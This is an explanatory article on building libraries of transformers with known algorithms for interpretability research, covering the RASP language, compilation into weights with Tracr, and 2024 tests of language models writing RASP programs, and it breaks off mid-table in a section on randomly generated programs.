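# Building libraries of transformers with known programs: RASP code written by language models and programs learned in training

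## Why interpretability needs transformers with known programs, and what RASP is

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a neural network's weights and internal activity, which algorithm the network runs. Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Researchers now have many methods for it, some of them fully automatic. These methods produce explanations, for example that one component copies a name or that a few others together make a comparison. Checking whether the explanations are right is harder, because nobody wrote the algorithm inside an ordinary language model and so there is no specification to compare them with.

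One way around this is to test the methods on networks whose algorithms researchers already know. A ground-truth transformer is a transformer whose algorithm is known because someone built it in, or constrained training so tightly that people can read it off afterwards. A library is a collection of ground-truth transformers, each with its program and weights. To build one, researchers need a notation for what a transformer computes. They usually use RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

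### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and single letters or numbers in the small tasks below. For each token, the network keeps a vector, a list of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer adds its output to this vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a kind of memory that carries information from earlier layers to later ones.

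Attention layers and feed-forward layers alternate along the stream. An attention layer contains one or more attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position $i$, a head computes a query vector, compares it with a key vector from every position $j$, and turns the resulting scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to 1. It then adds the weighted average $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$, where $v_j$ is a value vector from position $j$. The table of weights is the head's attention pattern. A feed-forward layer (or MLP, for multi-layer perceptron) applies the same function to the vector at each position separately. So when a computation needs information from two different positions, an attention head has to bring it together.

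A circuit is the set of attention heads, feed-forward layers and connections that carry out a model's computation on some task. Circuit discovery is the automated search for such a circuit. One common approach is to prune the connections whose removal barely changes the model's output.

### Why a circuit found by hand is a weak answer key

We can only score a discovery method if we know which components it should have found. For several years, developers of these methods used circuits that people had worked out by hand as the correct answers. They often used the circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2023 for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The task is to finish a sentence such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the name that has occurred only once.

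In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked how well this answer key fits the network. Using 10,000 samples of the task, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different input, and measured how often the model's output changed. On average, the output changed 2.8% of the time for components inside the published circuit and 0.9% of the time for components outside it. This roughly threefold difference gives some support to Wang and colleagues.

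Some components outside the circuit had a larger effect than some inside it. The lower quartile inside the circuit was 0.008, the same as the median outside, so about a quarter of the circuit's components had no more effect than a typical component outside it. These figures exclude the network's first feed-forward layer, whose effect was 0.999, meaning that replacing its activity changes the output almost every time. Wang and colleagues did not study that layer, and the answer key leaves it out of the circuit.

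These results don't prove the circuit wrong. Replacing one component at a time will understate the importance of any component that has a backup elsewhere, and Gupta and colleagues take the low scores throughout as a hint that the computation may be spread out or redundant. The first feed-forward layer may matter for nearly everything the model does, including handling names. But if a discovery method flags that layer, its score against the published circuit drops, and nobody can tell whether the method or the published circuit is wrong.

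More careful measurement may not solve this problem. Researchers usually support a proposed circuit by showing that it is faithful, meaning that the network still does the task when everything outside the circuit is knocked out. But there are several ways to knock components out, and they give different results. To learn which of these checks separates true circuits from false ones, researchers would have to run them on circuits already known to be true, and they have none for the models people care about.

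Careful analysis by hand has produced explanations that later needed correction, even for small networks. Olsson and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of a transformer's ability to learn from its prompt comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated passage by finding the previous occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Lindner and colleagues point out that Chan and colleagues showed the same year that this account had to be changed before it could explain the performance of even small attention-only transformers. Lindner and colleagues compare interpretability researchers to people trying to invent a microscope lens without ever having had a familiar shape to look at through it.

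### The five operations of RASP

Recurrent networks have a well-understood abstract counterpart in finite automata. Transformers had nothing similar until *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) proposed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Given an input of *n* tokens, a RASP program works only with sequences of *n* values and *n*-by-*n* tables of true and false. Each table, called a selector, shows which positions each position reads from and is RASP's counterpart of an attention pattern. Every program starts from two sequences, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the numbers 0 to *n* − 1), and builds everything else from them.

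Weiss and colleagues wrote part of RASP with ordinary arithmetic signs. The version that people compile into transformer weights is embedded in Python and has five named operations.

| Operation | Takes | Returns | Counterpart in a transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries, a comparison | a selector, true wherever the comparison holds between a key and a query | an attention pattern |
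| Aggregate | a selector and a sequence of values | for each position, the average of the values at its selected positions | what an attention head adds to the residual stream |
| SelectorWidth | a selector | the number of true entries in each row | an attention head with a feed-forward layer after it |
| Map | a function and one sequence | the function's result for each element | a feed-forward layer |
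| SequenceMap | a two-argument function and two sequences | the function's result for each pair of elements at the same position | a feed-forward layer |

Each row of a selector corresponds to a position that reads, and each column to a position it might read from. With keys [0, 1, 2], queries [1, 2, 3] and the comparison "key is less than query", the three rows are (true, false, false), (true, true, false) and (true, true, true). Given this selector and the values [10, 20, 30], Aggregate returns [10, 15, 20]. The first position reads only the 10, the second averages 10 and 20, and the third averages all three values. If a row has no true entry, Aggregate returns a default value for that position, which the programmer can set.

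When a row has exactly one true entry, Aggregate returns the selected value unchanged, so Select and Aggregate can move letters as well as numbers. To reverse a word, a program selects the mirror position for each position, where the key's index equals `length - indices - 1`, and aggregates the tokens, which turns "hey" into "yeh".

Aggregate computes averages, so it cannot add up or count, and even the length of the input has to be derived. Weiss and colleagues find the length by having every position read from all *n* positions of a sequence that holds a 1 at position 0 and a 0 everywhere else. The average is 1/*n*, and inverting it gives *n*. SelectorWidth uses the same method to count the *w* positions that any selector picks. It adds a marker token at the start of the input, and every position reads from the marker as well as from its *w* selected positions. A sequence with a 1 at the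 marker and a 0 elsewhere then averages to 1/(*w* + 1), and inverting this and subtracting one gives *w*. For example, a position that selects two others gets 1/3, which inverts to 3, so *w* is 2. In Weiss and colleagues' language, SelectorWidth is therefore a convenience built from Select and Aggregate, worth naming because many RASP programs depend on counting.

Map and SequenceMap are element-wise, meaning that the result at a position depends only on what is already at that position. RASP puts practically no limit on the function inside them. Weiss and colleagues justify this with the theorem that a wide enough feed-forward network can approximate almost any function as closely as one likes. A programmer can therefore put a good deal of ordinary code in a Map. In *TracrBench*, a library of RASP programs and their compiled transformers, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) include a program that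 marks which elements of a sequence are prime. The program is a single Map containing a normal Python function that loops over possible divisors. In RASP, all of this is one operation and uses no attention.

### Sorting [3, 1, 2]

Sorting is a better example because an element's final position depends on the other elements. If all elements differ, an element's position in the sorted list equals the number of elements smaller than it. The program uses this fact and has four lines in a slightly simplified notation.

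```
smaller  = Select(tokens, tokens, <)
target   = SelectorWidth(smaller)
arriving = Select(target, indices, ==)
result   = Aggregate(arriving, tokens)
```

On the input [3, 1, 2], the first line compares every element with every other, and the second line counts the true entries in each row.

| Reading element | 3 is smaller | 1 is smaller | 2 is smaller | Count (`target`) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
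| 3 | false | true | true | 2 |
| 1 | false | false | false | 0 |
| 2 | false | true | false | 1 |

So the 3 belongs at position 2, the 1 at position 0 and the 2 at position 1. Each element's current position now holds its destination, but the elements haven't moved yet. A transformer can't send a value from one position to another, because a head only reads values into each position. The third line therefore selects, for each output position, the element that belongs there, and the last line copies that element in.

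| Output position | 3 (target 2) | 1 (target 0) | 2 (target 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | true | false | 1 |
| 1 | false | false | true | 2 |
| 2 | true | false | false | 3 |

This version fails when elements repeat. In [2, 1, 2], both 2s count one smaller element, so both are assigned to position 1, and position 2 receives no element and takes the default value. *TracrBench* fixes this with a SequenceMap that adds a small fraction of each element's index to the element before the comparison. This separates equal elements without changing the order of the rest. If the fraction is a tenth, the keys become 2.0, 1.1 and 2.2, the counts become 1, 0 and 2, and the program returns [1, 2, 2].

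### Why a Python loop does not carry over

A programmer who has to sort a list in Python without the built-in function might write something like this.

```
for i in range(1, len(x)):
    while i > 0 and x[i-1] > x[i]:
        x[i-1], x[i] = x[i], x[i-1]
        i -= 1
```

The code swaps each element leftwards in turn until the element to its left is no larger. Sorting [3, 1, 2] takes two swaps, sorting [3, 2, 1] takes three, and a list already in order takes none. How long the inner loop runs depends on the numbers in the list, and every swap starts from the result of the one before.

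A standard transformer runs each layer in a fixed stack once, whatever the input, so it cannot take extra steps to sort a badly scrambled list. RASP builds this restriction into the language. The RASP sort makes all *n*² comparisons at once and then moves all the elements at once, so a longer list needs larger selectors but no more steps. Thurnherr and Scheurer remark that a conventional programmer would consider this procedure inefficient, though it is the straightforward one under RASP's constraints.

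RASP programs can't contain loops or branches that depend on the data, because their lines run before there is any input. The name `tokens` stands for a function that will return the input once someone supplies it, and each line combines such functions into a larger one. A Python statement such as "if the first token exceeds 3, do this" therefore has nothing to test. Loops are fine if the number of rounds is settled in advance, for instance by the maximum length of the input, since the loop then only writes out the same operations several times. A program can also choose between values inside an element-wise operation. Weiss and colleagues give the example of keeping the letters at even positions and putting a dash at the others, which turns "hello" into "h-l-o". The contents of a position can decide which value goes there, but not which operations the program performs.

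Select is also limited to comparing one key with one query, without considering anything else in the sequence. It can't directly express "read from the largest element", because whether an element is the largest depends on all the others. The program first has to count how many elements exceed each one, then select those whose count is zero. Much of RASP programming is this kind of preparation, in which one round of attention computes a fact about each position so that the next round can use it in a pairwise comparison.

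Finally, the output always has as many elements as the input. Many everyday tasks do not fit this constraint, and the programs in *TracrBench* show the usual workarounds. A program that returns the last element of a sequence fills the remaining positions with zeros. One that tests whether all elements are equal repeats the answer at every position. One that inserts a zero after each element drops the second half of the list because there is no room for it. Text generation can fit the constraint. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) treats the last element of the output as the prediction of the next token and ignores the rest.

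### Two routes to a library

RASP by itself produces only programs. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes two lines of work that connect such programs to actual networks, and either can be used to build a library. One is to write a RASP program and compile it into weights with Tracr, a compiler built by Lindner and colleagues. Somebody still has to write the programs, which Thurnherr and Scheurer describe as slow work with a steep learning curve, so they have a language model do it. The other is to train a transformer, which Friedman and colleagues constrain so tightly that, after it learns a task from examples, it can be converted directly into Python code. They call the result a Transformer Program. Its algorithm comes from gradient descent, and people learn what it is by reading the code, whereas a compiled network runs an algorithm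 that someone chose beforehand.

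## How a RASP program is compiled into weights

To compile a RASP program with Tracr, a researcher supplies the program, the tokens that can occur in its input, and the maximum input length. Tracr then calculates every weight directly, without training. It requires the tokens and the maximum length because it turns most of the program's functions into tables with an entry for every value that can occur. The resulting network therefore works only for those tokens and up to that length.

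*Tracr* divides the work into six steps.

1. Tracr traces the program into a graph. The graph starts from `tokens` and `indices`, each operation is a node, and the last node is the output.
2. It goes through the graph and lists the values that each sequence in the program can take.
3. It translates each operation separately. A Map or SequenceMap becomes a feed-forward block, a Select with its Aggregate becomes an attention head, and a SelectorWidth becomes a head followed by a feed-forward block.
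4. It assigns the blocks to layers, so that each block comes after the blocks whose results it uses.
5. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, meaning a set of directions that no other variable uses, and joins the blocks into a complete model.
6. It writes the weight matrices. Feed-forward blocks that share a layer become one wider block, and attention heads that share a layer sit side by side.

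Until the last step, the model is in an intermediate form called Craft. DeepMind, where Lindner and colleagues built Tracr, describes Craft as a small linear algebra library with named dimensions. In Craft, directions in the residual stream have labels such as `tokens:a`, and the compiler defines each matrix by its effect on these directions. Only step 6 depends on a particular software implementation. The compiled model is a decoder-only transformer, like GPT models, but it has no layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors in most trained transformers.

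### Two ways to store a variable

A variable here is any sequence the program computes, such as the count of smaller elements in the sorting program. Tracr stores each variable in one of two encodings. The categorical encoding uses one direction per possible value, with a 1 in the direction of the current value and a 0 in the others. If a variable can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, the value 2 becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). The numerical encoding stores the value as a magnitude along a single direction, so 2 is stored as 2. Variables are categorical unless the programmer marks them as numerical.

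The choice matters because an attention head computes averages. If a position reads a 1 and a 3, the numerical encoding gives an average of 2, but the categorical encoding gives (0, ½, 0, ½), which isn't the code for any value. A head can therefore move categorical values only if each position reads from at most one place. Reversing a word meets this condition, since every output position reads exactly one letter.

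Tracr accepts only the categorical encoding for keys and queries. A head scores a query against a key with a matrix, and with categorical variables the matrix can have a separate entry for each pair of values. If the tokens are 1, 2 and 3, the comparison "key is less than query" becomes three non-zero entries, for query 2 with key 1, query 3 with key 1, and query 3 with key 2. The compiler makes all the comparisons in advance, so the compiled sorting network doesn't compute which of two numbers is smaller when it runs. The same weights would sort letters if the tokens were a, b and c.

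| Operation | Categorical variables | Numerical variables |
|---|---|---|
| Select and SelectorWidth (keys and queries) | yes | no |
| Aggregate (values) | only if each position reads from at most one place | yes, but the released code averages only 0s and 1s |
| Map | yes | yes |
| SequenceMap | yes | only for weighted sums of the two inputs |

A Map can also convert one encoding into the other. A program that averages values and then uses the average as a key needs this conversion, which takes a feed-forward block.

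### What Tracr changes in RASP

One addition to the language is marking variables as categorical or numerical. Another is a start token, which must begin every input to a compiled network. It is needed because a row of a RASP selector may contain no true entry, but the weights of an attention head always sum to 1. Without the token, a position with no matching key would score every key equally and read the average of the whole input.

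The start token gives the head somewhere harmless to read from when a position selects nothing. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 1, the start token ½ and all other positions 0. It then multiplies the scores by 100 and applies the softmax, which makes each weight proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. If a position selects anything, the selected positions share almost all the weight equally, because their scores are equal. The start token's weight is then at most about $e^{-50}$, or 2 × 10⁻²², and unselected positions get even less. If a position selects nothing, the start token outweighs every other position by a factor of $e^{50}$ and the head returns the default value. Multiplying by 100 therefore makes an ordinary softmax head behave like a true/false selector. Lindner and colleagues added the start token for practical reasons, but they note that trained models sometimes use theirs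 in a similar way.

Tracr's biggest restriction is that programmers can't combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not", because an attention head has no natural counterpart for such combinations. Weiss and colleagues allow them. For example, their sorting program for lists with repeated elements selects a key if it is smaller than the query, or if the two are equal and the key comes earlier.

A programmer can express "not" by reversing the comparison. For "and", one could add the score matrices of the two selectors. A position that satisfies both conditions then scores 2, a position that satisfies one scores 1, and a start token with a score of 1.5 would outscore every position except those that satisfy both. Participants in a discussion of *Tracr* on the forum LessWrong concluded that support for "and" should be easy to add.

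"Or" is harder because the same sum gives the right positions a score of 1 or 2, when all of them should receive equal weight. After multiplication by 100, the scores are 100 and 200, so the head reads only from positions that satisfy both conditions. Lindner and colleagues prove that no attention matrix can represent "or" when the two selectors use separate variables, except in a few special cases, such as when one selector is always true or always false.

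A programmer can get around this by combining the two keys into one variable whose values are pairs, doing the same with the two queries, and comparing the pairs in a single Select. Lindner and colleagues could have made the compiler do this automatically but decided against it. Joining variables multiplies the number of values and requires additional feed-forward blocks, so a selector in the program would no longer correspond to one attention head in the network. That correspondence is useful in a ground-truth transformer because researchers can use it to identify what each head does.

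The restrictions seem mild in practice. Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in Weiss and colleagues' paper, though they had to rewrite a few. For lists with repeated elements, the index fractions from the previous section make the combined selector unnecessary.

### Counting letters in [a, b, a]

A program that counts how often each letter occurs in its input needs two lines.

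```
same  = Select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = SelectorWidth(same)
```

Suppose the possible tokens are a and b and the maximum length is 3. The graph runs from `tokens` through `same` to `count`. Tracr lists 0, 1, 2 and 3 as the possible values of `count`, which is categorical and so takes up four directions. The value 0 can't occur, because every token is equal to itself. The compiler uses simple rules that may list too many values but never too few, so a compiled network can contain directions that no input activates.

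On the input [a, b, a], the selector has the rows (true, false, true), (false, true, false) and (true, false, true). The compiled head has to turn these rows into counts, but it can only compute averages. The previous section described how RASP solves this with a marker token. Tracr already has such a token and uses it directly, so it treats SelectorWidth as a basic operation instead of building it from Select and Aggregate.

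For this purpose the start token gets a score of 1 instead of ½, so that each position attends to the positions it selects and also to the start token. The matrix that scores keys against queries has three non-zero entries, each equal to 100. One matches a with a, one matches b with b, and one links the start token to a direction that holds a 1 at every position. For the first a in the input, the scores against the start token, a, b and a are 100, 100, 0 and 100. The softmax divides the weight equally among the three 100s and leaves the b with about $e^{-100}$. The head averages values that are 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else.

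| Reading position | Weight on start token | Weight on a | Weight on b | Weight on a | Average the head writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| b | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

These are the averages $1/(w+1)$ from the previous section, and *Tracr* gives the same formula. The feed-forward block after the head has to take the reciprocal of each average and subtract one, which gives 2, 1 and 2.

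A feed-forward block multiplies its input by a matrix, replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU function), and multiplies by a second matrix, so it can't divide. But Tracr computed in step 2 that only four averages are possible, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, for counts of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The block therefore splits the number line into four intervals, one around each average, and returns the count for the interval its input falls in. If the boundaries lie halfway between neighbouring averages, they are at about 0.29, 0.42 and 0.75. Then 1/3 falls between 0.29 and 0.42 and gives 2, while 1/2 falls between 0.42 and 0.75 and gives 1. The output is [2, 1, 2].

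Each boundary $t$ takes two hidden units. For a large number $k$, the difference

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(k(x-t)+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(kx-kt)$$

is 0 when $x$ is clearly below $t$ and 1 when $x$ is above it, with a short ramp in between. The block adds up such steps to reach the right output. The steps have to become steeper as inputs get longer, because the averages move closer together. The gap between 1/3 and 1/4 is 0.083, but the gap between 1/30 and 1/31 is only about 0.001.

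The head also writes a number at the start token's own position, where it has no meaning, and the feed-forward block removes it again.

By default, every position can read the whole input. Language models usually have causal attention, where a position can read only itself and earlier positions, and Tracr has a setting for this. The setting changes what some programs compute. For example, the counting program returns [1, 1, 2] for [a, b, a], because the first a can't read the second. Lindner and colleagues warn that Weiss and colleagues' method for finding the input's length also stops working, because it has to read later tokens.

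### Functions of two variables

When a Map has categorical input and output, its feed-forward block is a lookup table with one entry for each input value. A SequenceMap takes two inputs and needs an entry for each pair of values. The block has one hidden unit for every pair, and the unit for value $i$ of the first variable and value $j$ of the second computes

$$h_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + y_j - 1).$$

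Here $x_i$ is 1 if the first variable has value $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_j$ does the same for the second. If both are 1, the unit outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one is 1, the result is 0, and if neither is, the sum is −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. So exactly one hidden unit is active at a time, and the second matrix writes the output for that unit's pair of values.

Combining a variable that has $m$ values with one that has $n$ values therefore takes $mn$ hidden units. In the example above, combining the letter with its count takes 2 × 4 = 8 units, two of which are for a count of 0 and never become active. With 26 letters and inputs of up to 20 tokens, the count has 21 listed values, so the table has 26 × 21 = 546 units.

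Functions of three variables get large quickly because a SequenceMap accepts only two inputs, so the programmer has to nest one inside another. If the result depends on every detail of the first two variables, the intermediate variable needs a separate value for each pair of their values. With 20 values per variable, the 400 intermediate values take up 400 directions of the residual stream, and the second lookup needs 20 × 400 = 8,000 hidden units. The workaround for combined selectors gets large for the same reason. A weighted sum of numerical variables avoids the problem because each variable needs only one direction, however many values it has.

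### Why compiled networks have surplus layers

The counting network needs an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, which is the order a transformer has them in. Lindner and colleagues' main example needs them in the opposite order. It computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are x, so for [x, a, c, x] it returns [1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2]. A feed-forward layer first marks each x with a 1, and an attention head then averages the marks. Because the stack has to start with an attention layer and end with a feed-forward layer, the compiled network has four layers, and the first and last do nothing.

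Those two empty layers come from the architecture. Tracr adds others because Lindner and colleagues used an approximate method to arrange the blocks, as finding the smallest arrangement is a hard optimisation problem. The compiler sets each block's depth to the number of operations on the longest path from the input to that block. It then merges two neighbouring depths if the earlier one contains only attention heads and the later one only feed-forward blocks.

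This misses some simple savings. Take a program with four blocks.

- Head A moves letters between positions.
- Feed-forward block B marks the vowels in the input.
- Feed-forward block C marks the vowels in A's result.
- Head D compares the marks from B with those from C.

Tracr gives A and B depth 1, C depth 2 and D depth 3. Because depth 1 contains both a head and a feed-forward block, the compiler doesn't merge it with depth 2. It puts C in a later layer than B, with an empty attention layer before C, and the network has six layers. Four would be enough, with A in the first, B and C in the second, D in the third and nothing in the fourth.

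*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that compiled transformers often have more layers than they need. An empty layer adds nothing to the residual stream, so it doesn't affect the output, but it leaves the network with extra components that circuit discovery methods can very easily rule out.

Tracr runs independent operations side by side where its rules allow. One of Lindner and colleagues' programs computes the fractions of opening and closing brackets, then subtracts one from the other. It has the same four layers as the program that computes a single fraction, and the subtraction goes into the last layer, which is empty in the single-fraction program.

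If each round of a fixed-length loop depends on the round before, each needs its own place in the stack of layers. A later compiler, *ALTA*, supports loops and can compile them into Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly.

### What the weights look like

Most of the weights in a compiled network are zero. The counting program's residual stream needs nine directions, excluding those for positions, which the program never uses. Three are for a, b and the start token, one always holds a 1, one holds the head's average, and four hold the count. The matrix that scores keys against queries, before Tracr splits it into the usual query and key matrices, has 9 × 9 = 81 entries, and only three are non-zero. The matrix that determines what the head writes also has 81 entries, and its only non-zero entry copies the start token's marker to the direction for the average.

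The number of zeros increases with the size of the program. A block reads and writes only a few variables, but its matrices span the whole residual stream, where Tracr reserves directions for every variable in every layer, even before the variable exists and after its last use. The input alone takes up much of the stream. In the program that computes the fraction of x tokens, 12 of the stream's 14 directions hold the input and the other two hold what the program computes.

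This layout wastes space but is easy to read. Each variable has its own directions, so anyone with the list of labels can see from the residual stream after each layer what the last component computed. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* also points out this advantage. Trained transformers come without labels and probably use the same directions for several features. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more like trained ones by compressing the residual stream, but the compressed networks did not always follow the original program.

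## Having a language model write the programs

Because Tracr compiles the programs, the size of a library depends mainly on how many programs someone can supply. In 2024 Thurnherr and Scheurer tested whether language models could write them, and presented the resulting library, *TracrBench*, at an ICML workshop. Gupta and colleagues also used GPT-4 to write 26 of the programs in *INTERPBENCH*.

### How Thurnherr and Scheurer chose the tasks

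Thurnherr and Scheurer asked language models to suggest algorithms, selected the suitable ones by hand, and took others from a 2024 paper by Michaud and colleagues. This gave them 121 tasks, each described in a sentence or two. Some tasks change each element independently, such as replacing each number with the sum of its digits. Others depend on the whole sequence, such as testing for a palindrome or swapping the largest and smallest elements. Many descriptions also specify what to return in edge cases, such as a sequence with only one element.

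They then asked GPT-4 to write a RASP program for each task, using the January 2024 preview version, which they considered the strongest model at the time. Of the 121 programs, 49 passed both an automatic check and an inspection by hand. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the other 72 themselves. *TracrBench* is therefore mostly a hand-written library, although *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes it as a set of programs generated by GPT-4.

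Once they had a correct program for every task, they set aside 20 programs as examples for the prompt and tested seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the remaining 101 tasks.

### What the prompt contains

The prompt opens with the task and at least one example input and output. For the task of replacing each element with the parity of its index, the example input is [5, 5, 5, 5] and the output is [0, 1, 0, 1]. The prompt then explains RASP, including the rules about output length and loops, and describes each of the five operations with its syntax and a worked example. Thurnherr and Scheurer also included the parts of Tracr's source code that define these operations. They made three versions of the prompt, with 0, 1 or 20 solved tasks.

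They used chain-of-thought prompting, asking the model to reason before writing any code. The model had to restate the task with a new example, write a plan, check the plan against the source code, list any changes, and then write the program. They repeated the task near the end of the prompt because the explanations in between run to several pages.

Some instructions concern the compiler, Tracr, more than the RASP language. Thurnherr and Scheurer told the models to use Aggregate only for moving single elements, because Tracr has problems with averages. They also told the models to avoid a function that fills a sequence with a constant, since it prevents compilation, and to use a Map that ignores its input instead.

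The prompt itself has mistakes. It includes a sample answer, a program meant to put the largest element at every position. For each element, the program counts how many elements are no larger, then selects the element whose count equals the length of the input. The method is sound, but the code tries to find the length with a Map that applies Python's `len` function to the tokens. A Map handles one token at a time, and a single number has no length, so the program stops with an error on the example given with it. To get the length, the code should have counted the entries of a selector that is always true.

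```
everything = Select(tokens, tokens, TRUE)
length     = SelectorWidth(everything)
```

Elsewhere, the prompt gives the last element of a result as `None` and, a few lines later, as 0. It is hard to tell how much these mistakes hurt the models' performance. A model that copied the faulty line would fail any task that depends on the length of the input, but the longest prompt also included 20 solved tasks whose code it could imitate instead.

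Each model had up to five attempts at a task, with a sampling temperature of 0.9, which makes the attempts differ. Every attempt started from scratch, with no information about why the previous one had failed. A task counted as solved if any attempt passed all five steps of an automatic check, which tests both the program and its compiled network. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved.

The success rate for a single attempt is lower than the pass rate. If all tasks were equally hard, a model that succeeded in 15% of its attempts would solve about 56% of the tasks within five tries, since 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 0.56.

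### How the models of 2024 did

The April 2024 version of GPT-4-turbo had the highest pass rate, solving 57 of the 101 tasks (56%) with 20 examples in the prompt. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus solved 46%, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 45%. Thurnherr and Scheurer tried all three versions of the prompt only with GPT-4-turbo and the older GPT-3.5-turbo, and both models did clearly better with more examples.

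The preview version wrote 49 correct programs for all 121 tasks, while GPT-4-turbo attempted 101 tasks and had 20 solved examples to learn from. The results therefore don't show how much GPT-4 improved between January and April.

For comparison, Thurnherr and Scheurer had GPT-4-turbo write ordinary Python programs for the same algorithms, and 96% of them were correct. So the model could nearly always interpret the task correctly and produce some method for doing it.

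Pass rates weight all tasks equally, but the tasks differ a lot in size. Thurnherr and Scheurer measure a task's difficulty by the number of RASP operations in its program, including each use of `tokens` and `indices`. They don't use lines of code because much of a program can be ordinary Python. The test for prime numbers, for instance, has only two RASP operations, `tokens` and Map. Most programs in the library have between 3 and 10 operations, but a few have many more, up to 43.

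The difficulty-weighted score gives more credit for longer programs. If task $i$ has $d_i$ operations, the score is

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{solved}} d_i}{\sum_{\text{all}} d_i},$$

the operations in the solved tasks divided by the operations in all tasks. Suppose there are four tasks with 3, 5, 8 and 24 operations, and a model solves the first three. Its pass rate is 75%, but its score is (3 + 5 + 8) / 40 = 0.40, because the task it failed contains more than half of all the operations.

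GPT-4-turbo scored 0.29, and GPT-4o did best with 0.31. Dividing a model's score by its pass rate gives the ratio of the average size of the programs it solved to the average size of all programs in the test.

| Model | Pass rate | Difficulty-weighted score | Average size of solved programs (all programs = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 56% | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46% | 0.23 | 0.5 |
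| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 0.27 | 0.6 |

By the same calculation, the programs that GPT-4-turbo failed to write had about three times as many operations as those it wrote correctly. The two Claude models solved almost the same number of tasks, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved somewhat larger ones.

The number of operations is only a rough measure of difficulty. Most algorithms can be written as several RASP programs of different lengths, and the count depends on which one is in the library. People wrote the programs for the tasks that the first model failed. If they wrote less compactly than GPT-4 did, some of those tasks look harder than they are.

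### Why the models found RASP harder than Python

Thurnherr and Scheurer suggest that the models did badly because their training data contains very little RASP. This is plausible, because Python is one of the most common languages in such data and RASP has hardly any users. But Python also allows loops that depend on the input, which RASP doesn't. The gap between 96% and 56% could come from either difference.

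The other explanation is that parallel algorithms are hard to devise, even in familiar notation. One of the 121 tasks is to return all ones if a sequence is in ascending order and all zeros if it isn't. In Python, a loop can stop at the first element that is smaller than the one before it. A RASP program can't stop early, so it has to mark every such drop, count the marks, and check that the count is zero. In simplified notation, the program could look like this.

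```
before   = Select(indices, indices - 1, ==)
previous = Aggregate(before, tokens)
drop     = SequenceMap(previous > tokens)
marked   = Select(drop, 1, ==)
drops    = SelectorWidth(marked)
result   = Map(drops == 0)
```

On [1, 3, 2], the second position fetches the value 1 and the third fetches 3. Only the third position has a drop, since 3 is greater than 2. Every position then counts one drop, so the output is [0, 0, 0]. These operations are simple, but a programmer who thinks of the task as a loop has to start again from a different idea to find them.

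The rest of the evidence also fits both explanations. Solved examples help a model with the notation and also show it how to replace loops with counting. The failures on long programs are consistent with both explanations too. If unfamiliar notation led a model to get each operation right only 95% of the time, it would complete 74% of programs with 6 operations and 29% of programs with 24. Long programs also tend to need more planning, so the second explanation predicts the same pattern.

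Some failures may have neither cause, because the automatic check also rejects programs that compute the right answer in RASP but don't compile correctly, whereas the Python programs never had to be compiled.

The tasks that GPT-4-turbo solved slightly favour the second explanation. It managed many small programs, so it could evidently write valid RASP after reading a description of the language. But this is weak evidence, because a program with a single Map needs very little notation. Two other tests would be better, though Thurnherr and Scheurer ran neither. One is to ask models for the same algorithms in NumPy, a widely used Python library for operations on whole arrays, and to forbid loops. If the models did well, lack of practice with RASP would be the more likely cause. The other is to describe the parallel algorithm in the prompt, so that the model only has to translate it.

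Thurnherr and Scheurer expected the results to improve as language models did. Nobody seems to have published a re-run of their test with a model from 2025 or 2026, so the figures describe only models from the first half of 2024. A re-run would need new tasks, because their solutions have been public since 2024 and a recent model may have been trained on them.

### Drawing programs at random

Some researchers want to train a decompiler, a network that takes the weights of a transformer and returns its program. This requires far more programs than people or language models have written, because a decompiler has to learn from many pairs of programs and weights. Tracr can produce these pairs by compiling programs, so in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) have a computer assemble programs at random.

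Their algorithm keeps a pool of variables that the next operation can use. The pool starts with only `tokens` and `indices`. The algorithm then repeats these steps.

1. It draws one of the five RASP operations. Operations that are common in hand-written programs have a higher chance.
2. It fills each input of the operation with a random variable of the right type from the pool. Functions and comparisons, such as "add" or "less than", come from separate lists.
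3. If the pool has no suitable variable, it draws a different operation. If no operation fits, it starts the whole program again.
4. It adds the result to the pool as a new variable.

At first, variables stay in the pool after use, so the pool grows. Once the pool reaches a set size, the algorithm removes variables as it uses them. Most operations take several inputs and return one result, so the pool then shrinks until one variable is left, which becomes the output. In the short example below, removal starts at the third step.

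| Step | Operation | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | `tokens`, `indices` |
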